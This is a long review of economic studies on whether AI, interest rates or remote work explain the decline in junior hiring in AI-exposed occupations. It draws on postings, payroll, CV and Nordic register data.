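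It is unclear how common such caution was in 2022 and 2023. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much office work it could automate but did not change their hiring plans. The argument about speed applies only to the early decline and cannot explain why the gap between exposed and other occupations kept growing after many more firms had adopted AI.

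### Junior and senior vacancies

Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel from the spring of 2022, and that junior vacancies stabilised sooner. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior vacancies should have fallen further than senior ones.

Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar result using a measure of observed AI use instead of exposure scores. Their article in Liberty Street Economics, *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (2026), also uses Lightcast's data and compares postings in each quarter with those in the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. The difference between junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fluctuated but showed no clear trend. Postings for exposed occupations as a whole fell behind other postings, but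 this began before 2022, did not speed up after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023.

That early start is also a problem for the interest-rate explanation. The Federal Reserve first raised rates in March 2022, so the rises cannot have started a divergence that was already under way in 2021, unless employers acted in anticipation. The 2021 start need not conflict with the peak that Iscenko and Curto Millet found, because postings for exposed occupations may have been growing that year, but more slowly than postings for shops and restaurants reopening after the pandemic.

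Junior and senior postings may also be less similar than they appear, because Lightcast infers seniority from job titles and descriptions. Any error puts a junior vacancy in the senior series or the reverse, which makes the two series look more alike.

Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, draw a different conclusion from Lightcast's data in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. They compared occupations within the same industry in Texas, using Claude conversations to estimate the share of each occupation's tasks that AI can automate. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, postings fell by an additional 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025. The results were similar for the whole country. Firms present throughout the period cut their postings by about as much, so the decline did not come from new firms that need fewer staff.

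Ten percentage points is a large difference because the average share in their data is only a little over 4%. Dodini and Smith estimate that automation by AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

Comparing occupations within an industry removes the effect of a slump that hits all technology jobs equally, but not the effect of a correction aimed at particular staff, such as when a software company that hired too many programmers during the pandemic then advertises for fewer of them. Still, the Dallas result shows that the New York finding that the gap stopped growing after 2023 depends partly on which occupations are compared.

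### The ageing example

Iscenko and Curto Millet also use arithmetic to show how a general hiring freeze can look like a freeze on beginners.

Their example is an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For one year, employers hire and dismiss nobody. The table gives each age 100 workers and assumes that people retire after 65.

| Age group | Before the freeze | One year later | Change |
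|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | 400 | 300 | −25% |
| 26–30 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 31–34 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 35–40 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 41–49 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 50–65 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| All | 4,400 | 4,300 | −2% |

The 100 workers who were 25 turn 26 and move into the next group. Normally 100 new 22-year-olds would replace them, but this year there are none. Each older group loses 100 people to the group above or to retirement, and gains 100 from the group below.

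The example shows that a steep fall in employment among young workers does not prove that employers have turned against them. It does not explain why the fall was concentrated in exposed occupations, since a hiring freeze among warehouse workers would also remove a quarter of those aged 22 to 25. Hiring must have fallen further in exposed occupations than in others to produce a gap between them. Iscenko and Curto Millet say that it did, and the postings support them, but the arithmetic is the same whether high interest rates or AI made employers cut back.

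The older groups stay level only because nobody in the example quits. Suppose instead that a tenth of workers at every age leave each year and that employers normally replace them with people of the same age. A one-year hiring freeze then shrinks the 22–25 group by 32.5% and every older group by 10%. A milder but general cut in hiring should therefore have had some effect on the employment of older workers in exposed occupations. ADP's records show hardly any. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10% between November 2022 and June 2026. The government's employer records fit the example better. According to Meng and Chen, employment of older workers in exposed industries fell about 5% behind that in other industries.

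Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how fast young workers aged out of the 22–25 group or how often they moved between exposure quintiles. This does not rebut the ageing argument, because the usual rate of ageing, combined with fewer new hires, is enough to shrink the group. Their finding that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers by more than normal turnover would explain is a better answer.

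A single cut in hiring can reduce young workers' employment for several years. If employers in the example cut their yearly intake from 100 to 80 and keep it there, the 22–25 group is down 5% after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four. The full adjustment takes four years at most, and less where young workers change jobs often. A cut in the spring of 2022 could therefore have gone on widening the gap until about the spring of 2026, long after rates had peaked. The Stanford economists count the widening after that peak as evidence against interest rates as the cause.

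The Federal Reserve began lowering interest rates in September 2024. If high rates had caused the decline in hiring in occupations exposed to AI, hiring should have started to recover since then. But the Stanford dashboard showed the decline still deepening in October 2026, which is hard to explain by the rate rises of 2022 alone.

### Are exposed occupations more sensitive to interest rates?

The rate rises can explain the gap only if they hurt exposed occupations more than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most exposed quintile work in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They describe these industries as the most sensitive to the cost of capital and to economic uncertainty. Postings for exposed occupations also fell more than other postings in early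 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause.

They cite a 2020 study by Gregor Zens, Maximilian Böck and Thomas Zörner, which found that changes in monetary policy have a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied, using data from the same study, that occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction work, for example, depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure to AI. The two readings are compatible because in 2020 "easy to automate" did not mean work that a language model could do.

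The Stanford economists then split occupations at the median by sensitivity to interest rates. In both halves, young workers' employment fell more in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the average occupation.

In August 2026 they added the Zens measure to their comparison of the most and least exposed quintiles as a control. The estimate for young workers barely moved, from −0.179 to −0.178. In the panel of firms that starts in 2021, the control made slightly more difference and reduced the estimate from −0.193 to −0.174. (Meng and Chen's triple difference from employer records is also −0.178, but that is a coincidence.)

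This result depends on the measure of sensitivity, which has serious weaknesses. Zens and colleagues estimated it from changes in monetary policy before 2020, and it mainly reflects how interest rates affect industries that produce goods. It does not distinguish young workers from older ones, and it groups occupations more coarsely than the AI exposure scores do. A rise in rates may affect a software company differently from a builder, for instance by making investors less willing to fund growth that is not yet profitable. If that happened in 2022, the measure would not capture it, and the estimate would stay near −0.178 even if interest rates had caused much of the decline.

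Other tests are inconclusive. Tucker separately estimates from employer records that unexpected changes in monetary policy account for up to a quarter of the decline, and Meng and Chen could not find a measure of sensitivity strong enough to rule out a larger role. In their household-survey comparison, excluding the fifth of occupations most sensitive to the business cycle reduced the gap from −0.127 to −0.092, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. Sweden's population registers allow another test of the timing.

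### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

Frank and colleagues looked for the start of the decline in two other sources. One is the monthly count of people claiming unemployment benefits, which each state reports by the claimant's last occupation. They divided the number of claimants from each occupation by the number of people employed in it to estimate its unemployment risk from January 2015 to October 2025. The records distinguish only 22 broad groups of occupations, ranging from construction, the least exposed to AI, to computing and mathematics, the most exposed.

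People in exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of unemployment than other workers. Their advantage grew during the pandemic, when many of them could work from home, and shrank quickly from early 2022. In some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. The risk in exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off in most states. In a few states, including California and Washington, it rose further for computing workers.

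Frank and colleagues also test the effect of interest rates directly. When they model a change in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the estimated change is large and highly significant. They then let the effect of exposure vary with the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls. At a rate of 5%, this model predicts most of the observed narrowing between exposed and other occupations. With interest rates included, the change after ChatGPT's release is no longer significant and adds almost nothing to what the model explains.

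This shows that November 2022 is a poor marker of when conditions worsened. It is weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. Apart from the milder rises of 2015 to 2018, the test depends on a single episode, in which the rate climbed from March 2022 and then stayed high for more than a year. Any other factor that followed the same path would fit equally well. Frank and colleagues list the end of the pandemic hiring boom and the 2022 tax change on software development among the possible causes, and do not choose between them. The comparison is also biased against AI as an explanation, because the model treats AI as arriving in a single month, while firms adopted it over several years.

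Unemployment claims also miss most graduates looking for a first job. This may be why claims levelled off after 2022 while the gap in ADP's records, which came from reduced hiring, kept growing.

To study new graduates, the researchers used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class, they compared its share of the most exposed tenth of jobs with its share of all jobs started in the same month:

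job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) ÷ share of all jobs

If the class of 2022 accounted for 10% of all job starts in a month but only 9% of starts in the most exposed jobs, its job gap was −10. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse, but their shortfall began before ChatGPT was released and changed little at its release. They also had trouble getting well-paid jobs, whether or not those jobs were exposed to AI, so graduates seem to have faced a broader problem.

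Some results did change after the release. Jobs more exposed to AI had paid graduates a premium, and about 70% of it disappeared for jobs that started in December 2022 or later. This would be expected if AI had reduced the value of beginners' work, but the salaries were estimated with a statistical model rather than taken from pay records. Graduates also appeared to take longer to find exposed jobs than before, mostly because the researchers could follow recent classes for a shorter time. When they counted only jobs started within a year of graduation, the class of 2023 still found exposed jobs faster than other jobs.

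Frank and colleagues used millions of university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered skills that AI can perform. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly sooner. The syllabuses end in 2017, and the study cannot account for which students chose these courses.

### Changes since 2023

The strongest case for an effect of AI comes from a later period than the one the Google economists emphasise. In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that part of the early decline had other causes. When they used firm-time effects to control for firm-wide changes, the decline in the most exposed occupations became notable only in 2024.

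Before 2024, most of the decline came from firms that reduced their young staff in general, as one would expect if firms with many exposed jobs had been short of money or had overhired during the pandemic. From 2024, the same firms also began to favour young workers in less exposed occupations, and by then AI was good enough and common enough to be a plausible reason. The evidence for this second stage is now weaker, because the August 2026 revision made the within-firm estimates smaller and more sensitive to the choice of method.

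The content of job advertisements also changed from late 2023. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) sampled 9.4 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and assess whether AI could substantially reduce the time those tasks take. Each posting therefore has its own exposure score, which can change when an employer rewrites the job. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

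The average can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. The study separates the two as follows:

change in average exposure = effect of a different mix of jobs + effect of different tasks within jobs + interaction

Suppose that half of all postings are for analysts, with an exposure of 60%, and half are for technicians, with an exposure of 20%. The average is 40%. Later, analysts make up 40% of postings and their exposure is 50%, while technicians' exposure is unchanged, so the average falls to 32%. The change in the mix of jobs lowers the average by 4 points, and the change in analysts' tasks lowers it by 5. The interaction between the two adds back 1 point, because the tasks changed in a job that had become less common.

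From the third quarter of 2023, changes in the mix of jobs accounted for 52% of the actual decline and changes in tasks for 39.5%. For senior roles, employers changed the mix earlier, and this accounted for about 71% of the decline. For junior roles, they changed both the mix and the tasks. A count of junior vacancies would not show the change in tasks, since a firm may advertise as many junior roles as before but change the work involved.

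The timing fits the arrival of AI products for companies. But the calculation divides up the change and does not identify its cause, so a slump in software hiring for any reason would appear as a change in the mix of jobs. Some of the apparent change in tasks may also come from how employers write advertisements, particularly if they now use AI to draft them.

### Junior vacancies in 2026

The newest figures, unlike those in the earlier studies, show junior and senior job postings diverging. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that postings for senior roles rose by 13.5% between January 2025 and May 2026, while postings for entry-level roles fell by about 6%. Most of the gap opened in early 2026, after the period covered by the Google study.

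Mid-level postings fell by 6.7% over the same period, slightly more than entry-level ones. Employers therefore seem to want more people with long experience, and fewer beginners and people with two to four years of experience. Senior roles are still only 14% of postings, compared with 46% for entry-level roles.

Declines in the entry-level share of postings do not closely match industries' exposure to AI. Between 2019 and 2025, that share fell by 5.2 percentage points in healthcare, which has relatively little exposure to AI, and by just over 1 point in technology, where the mid-level share fell by 7.7 points and the senior share rose by 9. Few technology postings were entry-level to begin with, and in early 2026 only 4.5% of software development postings were for entry-level roles.

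Software job postings also remain low at every level of seniority. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Indeed's postings for developers were 29% below their pre-pandemic level and those for data and analytics jobs were 38% below. Indeed Hiring Lab reported that postings across all occupations were about 1% above their pre-pandemic level in June.

### What postings mismeasure

The number of hires per advertisement can change over time, and AI may be adding to the "ghost" jobs that employers never mean to fill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them. If so, postings since 2023 overstate the demand for workers, and hiring in exposed occupations could still be falling even though the New York researchers found that postings had levelled off.

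The spring 2022 peak may also be misleading because Indeed averages the number of postings open each day, so a job that takes two months to fill counts twice as much as one that takes a month. Workers were scarce in early 2022, and many vacancies probably stayed open for a long time. Part of the fall from the peak would then reflect faster recruitment rather than fewer hires.

Dodini and Smith note that Lightcast's data on online postings also under-represent farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services. Most of these occupations have little exposure to AI, so researchers are comparing exposed occupations with an incomplete group.

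Seniority is particularly hard to measure. The simplest method is to count postings that ask for little experience, but fewer employers now say how much they require. According to SHRM's *Experience and Education Requirements in Job Postings Decline*, 40% of postings gave a number of years in April 2022, and a smaller share did two years later. University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?* tracks postings that require up to three years of experience and leaves out those that state no requirement, so it covers a shrinking share of the market. The job site Indeed uses software to classify each posting by its responsibilities and the training it requires. In manual checks, about 95% of the classifications were correct.

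Even an accurate count of junior vacancies would not measure how many young workers get them, because experienced workers also apply. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, people with at least ten years' experience sent 49% of their applications on Indeed to entry-level roles in May 2026.

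## Remote work as a rival explanation

Most jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. Offices closed in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and working from home never fell back to its old level. If remote work makes employers less willing to hire beginners, studies that sort occupations by AI exposure may wrongly attribute that effect to AI. Lambert and Schindler (2026) make this case in *The Broken Ladder*, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They published the paper in May 2026 and revised some of its estimates in September.

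### Why remote work could reduce junior hiring

Beginners often cost firms more than they contribute at first, because experienced staff have to train them and check their work. Firms hire them anyway because some will become experienced staff. Remote work can make hiring beginners less worthwhile, because supervising them remotely takes more time and they learn more slowly when they can't watch colleagues or ask them quick questions.

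Lambert and Schindler put this into a model of a firm that chooses how many juniors and seniors to hire:

junior share of hires = 1 ÷ (1 + k × value of a senior ÷ value of a junior)

Here k is the cost of recruiting juniors relative to seniors. The value of a junior is what the firm gains from their present work, minus their pay and the senior time they use, plus what it can expect to gain if they become a senior. In the model, the junior share falls when juniors take longer to become seniors, but only if a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior. It also falls when juniors need more supervision, if firms pay juniors no more, relative to what they produce, than they pay seniors.

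If k is 1, a senior is worth 100 to the firm and a junior is worth 80, juniors make up 44% of hires. If remote work lowers a junior's value to 60 and nothing else changes, their share drops to 38%. AI would lower the share in the same way if it made juniors less valuable relative to seniors, so the model shows only that remote work could have reduced the share of juniors hired.

More direct evidence comes from a Fortune 500 company. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York article by Emanuel, Harrington, and Pallais (2026), reports that employees there got more feedback and mentoring when they worked next to their teammates. Even a short distance sharply reduced the feedback, and younger workers lost the most. The underlying study, which Lambert and Schindler cite, found that engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback.

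The company also hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except for teams spread across several locations, where it kept choosing more experienced people. This comparison is valuable because AI and interest rates affected both kinds of team at the same firm. But it covers a single company, and the engineers were software developers, who routinely comment on each other's code. Beginners in other office jobs may depend more or less on that kind of feedback.

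### Omitted-variable bias

When a regression leaves out a cause, it attributes some of that cause's effect to any included factor that tends to occur with it. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. For AI and remote work, the error has a simple form:

AI estimate on its own = AI effect + remote-work effect × slope

The slope is how much higher remote-work exposure is, on average, in occupations with one more unit of AI exposure. Suppose AI has no effect on junior hiring, remote work lowers the junior share by 2 points per unit of exposure, and the slope is 0.65. In a regression that includes only AI exposure, the estimated effect of AI would then be a 1.3-point drop in the junior share per unit of exposure.

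Lambert and Schindler measure an occupation's remote-work exposure by the share of its job postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one day of remote work. They take AI exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Software developers, accountants and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers are near the bottom.

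To separate the effects of remote work and AI, researchers can put exposure to both in one regression, which then relies on occupations that the two measures rank differently. Economist David Deming's Forked Lightning article, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, gives the examples of lawyers, who rank higher on remote work than on AI, and receptionists, who rank higher on AI. If remote work explains the decline, junior hiring should have fallen more in occupations like law, and Deming reports that it did.

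### The separate and joint estimates

The data on new hires come from Revelio Labs, a company that assembles online CVs, mostly from LinkedIn. It assigns each job to one of seven levels of seniority, based on the job title and the person's earlier career, and Lambert and Schindler count the lowest two levels as junior. This broad definition covered about two thirds of all hires in 2019. In the United States, average monthly junior hires fell from 1.14 million in 2017–19 to 820,000 in 2023–25, while hires at higher levels rose from 545,000 to 573,000, so the junior share fell from 68% to 59%.

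The second outcome is the share of Lightcast's job postings that ask for no more than three years' experience. More than half of American postings and about 80% of Australian ones don't mention experience, so the researchers give extra weight to postings that mention it but otherwise resemble those that don't.

They then compare how much each outcome changed from 2017–19 to 2023–25 across occupations with different levels of exposure. The table shows the percentage-point change associated with one standard deviation more exposure. "Alone" regressions include one exposure, and "joint" regressions include both.

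| Outcome and unit of comparison | Remote work, alone | Remote work, joint | AI, alone | AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by state and occupation | −1.69 | −1.42 | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Junior share of hires, by firm and occupation | −1.88 | −1.57 | −1.59 | −0.45 |
| Postings asking for up to 3 years, by state and occupation | −1.04 | −1.12 | −0.63 | +0.11 |
| Postings asking for up to 3 years, by firm and occupation | −1.29 | −1.17 | −1.03 | −0.15 |

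In separate regressions for AI exposure and remote-work exposure, a difference of two standard deviations in either one predicts a fall by 2025 of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires and about 3 points in the share of postings open to people with little experience. When the regressions include both, the remote-work estimates barely change, but none of the AI estimates is distinguishable from zero.

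The first row shows the bias at work. The estimates imply a slope of about 0.655:

AI alone: −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.655) = −1.34

If the joint regression is right, more than two thirds of the original AI estimate was remote work's effect. Leaving AI out of the regression likewise inflates the estimate for remote work, but only slightly, because that estimate picks up only a small AI effect.

Carpenters are about one standard deviation below average in remote-work exposure, and financial analysts are about one above. Lambert and Schindler estimate that by 2025, relative to carpentry, about 1 in 20 financial analyst hires had switched from a junior to a more experienced person, and about 1 in 33 postings had switched to asking for more than three years' experience.

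These differences are small compared with the overall decline. With the mix of occupations held fixed, the junior share of hires had fallen by 8 to 11 points in all four countries by 2025. If the share fell about 5 points more for analysts than for carpenters, it must also have fallen considerably in carpentry and similar trades, even though few carpenters work from home or use a language model. The study compares occupations with one another, so it can't explain a decline that they share. A general hiring slump or changes in how people write their CVs could be responsible.

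### How firm is the result?

When the effects of AI and remote work are estimated together, the AI estimates are small but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +0.3 points in the comparison by state and occupation, and from −1.4 to +0.5 in the comparison by firm. The data are consistent with no AI effect, but also with one nearly as large as the estimated effect of remote work.

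The remote-work result does not depend on a single occupation or country. When Lambert and Schindler dropped each broad occupational group in turn, including computing, the estimate stayed negative and significant. Leaving out office and administrative workers changed the estimate most, from −1.42 to −1.11. Remote work had a significant negative effect on new hires in each of the four countries. Britain was the only country where the effect of AI also remained significant in a regression that included both.

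Lambert and Schindler used a simulation to test whether error in the AI score could make remote work look like the explanation when AI was the real cause. The remote-work measure records what employers offered in 2021 and 2022, while the AI score is a judgement about what a language model could do. A noisier measure tends to look less important when it is compared with a more accurate one. The simulation assumed that only AI mattered and added random error to the AI score. Even when the score contained as much error as information, the effect was wrongly attributed to remote work less than 5% of the time.

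That test covers only random error, not the possibility that exposure scores systematically miss where firms use AI. The researchers also tried other measures, and remote work had a larger estimated effect than AI in 21 of 24 comparisons, including nearly all of those that used the Anthropic Economic Index. However, when they replaced the record of remote job offers with an estimate of which jobs people could do from home, AI had the larger estimated effect on hiring in two of the three firm-level comparisons. Remote work's advantage therefore depends partly on measuring what firms actually offer.

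An omitted variable could also bias the remote-work estimate. Education is an obvious candidate, because jobs that allow remote work are mostly graduate jobs and the main regressions do not control for education. By the paper's calculation, a variable that explained 4% to 8% of the remaining variation in both remote-work exposure and junior hiring would eliminate the estimate for remote work alone, compared with 0.4% to 2% for the estimate for AI alone.

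Neither explanation fits the timing well. Deming points out that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused that part of the fall. But remote work rose from 5% of American workdays in 2019 to more than 60% during the pandemic, and was 25% in May 2026. If it alone determined junior hiring, the worst years should have been 2020 and 2021. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed whom they hired only once emergency remote arrangements had become permanent, in 2022 and 2023. Their data don't test this directly, but it is plausible, since a firm that expects everyone back in the office soon has no reason to give up on training.

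### Firms that offered remote work

Exposure scores can't show whether a particular firm let people work from home, so Lambert and Schindler also used job postings. They classed a firm as a remote-work adopter if at least one of its postings in 2021 or 2022 offered remote or hybrid work. They then sorted groups of workers at each firm into 25 cells, by quintiles of AI exposure and remote-work exposure, and compared adopters with non-adopters in the same cell.

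After 2022, the junior share of hires fell by 1.0 to 1.3 points more at adopters than at non-adopters, depending on the controls. The share of postings asking for three years' experience or less fell by about the same amount. In the May version, Lambert and Schindler reported 0.7 to 1.2 points for the two outcomes together.

This is better evidence than the exposure scores provide, because it compares firms matched on AI exposure, whose staff do similar work. It still doesn't separate the effects of remote work from those of AI adoption. Firms that moved quickly to remote work may also have adopted AI quickly, and the researchers had no comparable record of which firms adopted AI.

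The remote-work explanation has less support when states are compared. Within each occupation, the share of postings offering remote work varied by state. In a regression that controls for the occupation's overall remote-work exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in this share predicts a fall of 0.13 points in the junior share of hires, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a significant fall of 0.44 points in the junior share of postings. Lambert and Schindler attribute the weak result to the overlap between the two remote-work measures, which leaves little variation to study.

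The authors claim less than the headlines about their work suggest. They say their findings concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025. They do not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, or dispute studies that identify AI's effects without occupational exposure scores. The University of Warwick announced the study under a firmer title, *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, but the announcement also calls for detailed data on workplace AI adoption so that researchers can separate AI's effects from those of remote work.

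### The same test in payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation in ADP's payroll records, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Before they controlled for it, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most AI-exposed quintile than in the least exposed. Controlling for it narrowed the gap to 15.2 points. A simpler control, for whether people can do the job from home, left the gap at 17.3 points.

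Also controlling for education and interest-rate sensitivity reduces the gap to 8 points, which is no longer significant. Remote work contributes little to that reduction, because the education control alone reduces the gap to 9 points.

Among occupations that people can't easily do from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. These exposed occupations include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, much of whose work AI could do. Remote work can't easily explain the slower growth, unless it reduced the need for on-site staff by emptying the offices where they worked.

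These tests concern the number of young people employed, but Lambert and Schindler study the share of hires that are junior. The Stanford team therefore repeated Lambert and Schindler's regression by state and occupation in ADP's data. The results below are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, relative to 2019.

| Exposure | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
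| AI, alone | −0.43 | −0.48 | −0.76 | −0.81 | −1.06 |
| AI, joint | −0.59 | −0.64 | −0.98 | −0.85 | −1.52 |
| Remote work, alone | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Remote work, joint | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.05 | +0.59 |

This is the reverse of what the CVs show. In the joint regression, the AI estimate grows and the negative effect of remote work disappears.

The joint AI estimate for 2018 is −0.59, which is statistically significant and almost as large as the estimate for 2022, although no firm could have been using ChatGPT in 2018. Apparently the baseline year, 2019, was unusually good for young hires in exposed occupations, which makes every later year look worse. Measured from 2018 instead, the estimate for 2025 would be −0.93 rather than −1.52. The estimate also fell by about 0.9 points between 2022 and 2025, so a decline remains, but it is smaller than the headline figure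 suggests.

### Why the two sources disagree

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data, since their regression is nearly the same as Lambert and Schindler's. ADP's panel consists mostly of larger American firms, while the CVs come from firms of all kinds in four countries but lean towards office workers. The other countries can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Lambert and Schindler get much the same result for the United States alone.

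The regressions also define a "junior" hire differently, by age in the payroll version and by the level of the role in the CV version. A 23-year-old hired into a more senior role is therefore junior in the payroll version but not in the CV version. Two thirds of all hires in the CV data were junior in 2019, so that group must include many people well over 25.

Both results could therefore be correct. Remote work may have led firms to fill fewer junior roles, while AI may have reduced the chances of the youngest applicants. But there is no strong reason to expect this division, and differences in coverage could produce the same contrast. Applying both definitions of "junior" to the same records would show how much the definition matters. The Stanford team describes its own comparison as predictive and says it does not establish what either AI or remote work caused.

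### Unemployment among young graduates

Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied unemployment instead of hiring. Among college graduates under 29, the unemployment rate rose from 3.1% in 2017–19 to 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell from 1.9% to 1.8%. The increase was concentrated in jobs that people can do from home, such as software engineering. Unemployment among young graduates in these jobs rose by almost 1 percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24. In on-site jobs, such as mechanical engineering, the unemployment gap between young and older graduates widened in 2020 and soon returned to normal.

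From these figures, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment up to 2024. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it probably overstates the effect of remote work, because software engineering and mechanical engineering differ in more than where people work. If software firms froze hiring because they had overhired during the pandemic, young applicants would have suffered most, whether or not the jobs were remote.

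The researchers also held AI exposure constant and found that the difference between young and older workers persisted. But their main comparison ends in 2024, when few firms had adopted AI. In Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026), Harrington said the story could change over the next few years.

### Did remote work prepare firms for AI?

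Deming argues that remote work and AI damaged entry-level office jobs one after the other, so they are not really rival explanations. These jobs used to combine routine work with an apprenticeship. A new consultant, for example, built spreadsheets and slides and learned the business by sitting among people who knew it. Remote work weakened the apprenticeship, and AI then became a cheap way to do the routine work.

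Remote work may also have made routine work easier to automate. When staff could no longer talk across a desk, firms moved their tasks into support tickets, shared documents and message threads, which a language model can read. Deming compares this change to the shipping container, which put goods into standard boxes that cranes could lift.

Remote work also gave employers a larger pool of experienced applicants. Deming reports that fewer than 4% of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace in 2019, compared with over 12% of new hires today. A firm that can recruit experienced people from anywhere has less reason to train its own.

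Some evidence suggests that remote work led to AI adoption. The Forked Lightning article cites research by Gregor Schubert, who found that firms that adopted remote-work technology during the pandemic were later more likely to invest in AI. If remote work did lead to AI adoption, a regression that includes both can't cleanly separate their effects, because part of the estimate for remote work would be the effect of the AI those firms later adopted.

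Lambert and Schindler's estimates partly test whether remote work and AI reinforced each other. If they did, occupations highly exposed to both should have lost more junior hiring than the sum of the separate effects. They lost no more than that in the comparison by firm, and less in the comparison by state and occupation. This counts against a strong combined effect so far, though exposure to AI is a poor guide to which firms adopted it. Deming thinks the spread of AI agents after Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in May 2025 is a better starting point for AI's effects than ChatGPT's release. If so, the study's data, which end in 2025, cover only a few months in which a combined effect could have appeared.

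## Population registers in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark

Studies of American workers reach different conclusions partly because every data source has gaps. ADP's panel has few small firms, tax records lack occupations, and household surveys include few young people. Nordic registers avoid most of these gaps. Employers in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark report each employee's pay to the authorities every month, and researchers can link the reports to the employee's age and occupation.

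Economists in all four countries have used these registers to look for the pattern that the Stanford payroll study found. In Sweden, the relative employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations fell from 2024. In Norway, a similar gap appears only in a narrow age group and only since spring 2025, and in Finland there is none. In Denmark, young workers' relative employment also fell, but no more at workplaces that had adopted AI than at others.

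### What a full count solves

A register has no sampling error, even for groups as narrow as young software developers, and its coverage does not depend on which firms buy payroll services or which workers post a CV. Norway's register holds about 3.1 million employment records a month and leaves out only the self-employed.

A full count still leaves some uncertainty. Researchers want to know whether exposed occupations did worse than they would have without AI, and a country has only about 400 occupations to compare. If one large employer closes a call centre, the employment figures for a whole exposure group can shift. The margins of error in these studies mostly reflect this kind of variation.

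The Norwegian and Finnish studies cover only the private sector, and some of their comparisons include only larger firms. Most of the AI exposure scores were built for American occupations and fit Nordic ones imperfectly. In Norway, 58% of the scored occupations depend on at least one partial match between the American and international classifications.

### The Swedish timing test

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used this gap to separate the effects of higher rates from those of AI, which are also at issue in the American dispute over job postings. If higher rates reduced demand for workers in occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for those jobs should have started to fall behind others in April. If AI reduced demand,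 they should have kept pace until the end of the year.

The test uses 4.6 million advertisements from January 2020 to February 2026 on Platsbanken, Sweden's largest recruitment site. Lodefalk and colleagues ranked occupations by an index called DAIOE, which is based on how well AI systems perform on benchmark tests, and treated the top quarter as exposed. They then estimated:

log advertisements = occupation effect + month effect + a × (exposed, from April 2022) + b × (exposed, from December 2022)

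The occupation effect accounts for the usual number of advertisements for each occupation, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all occupations. *a* is then the relative change in advertisements for exposed occupations after the first rate rise, and *b* is the further change after ChatGPT's release. The estimate for *a* was −0.127, a fall of about 12%. The estimate for *b* was −0.062, a fall of about 6%, which could be chance (p = 0.11). Advertisements also fell at every level of exposure from the spring of 2022. Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that the decline in advertisements follows interest rates more closely than AI.

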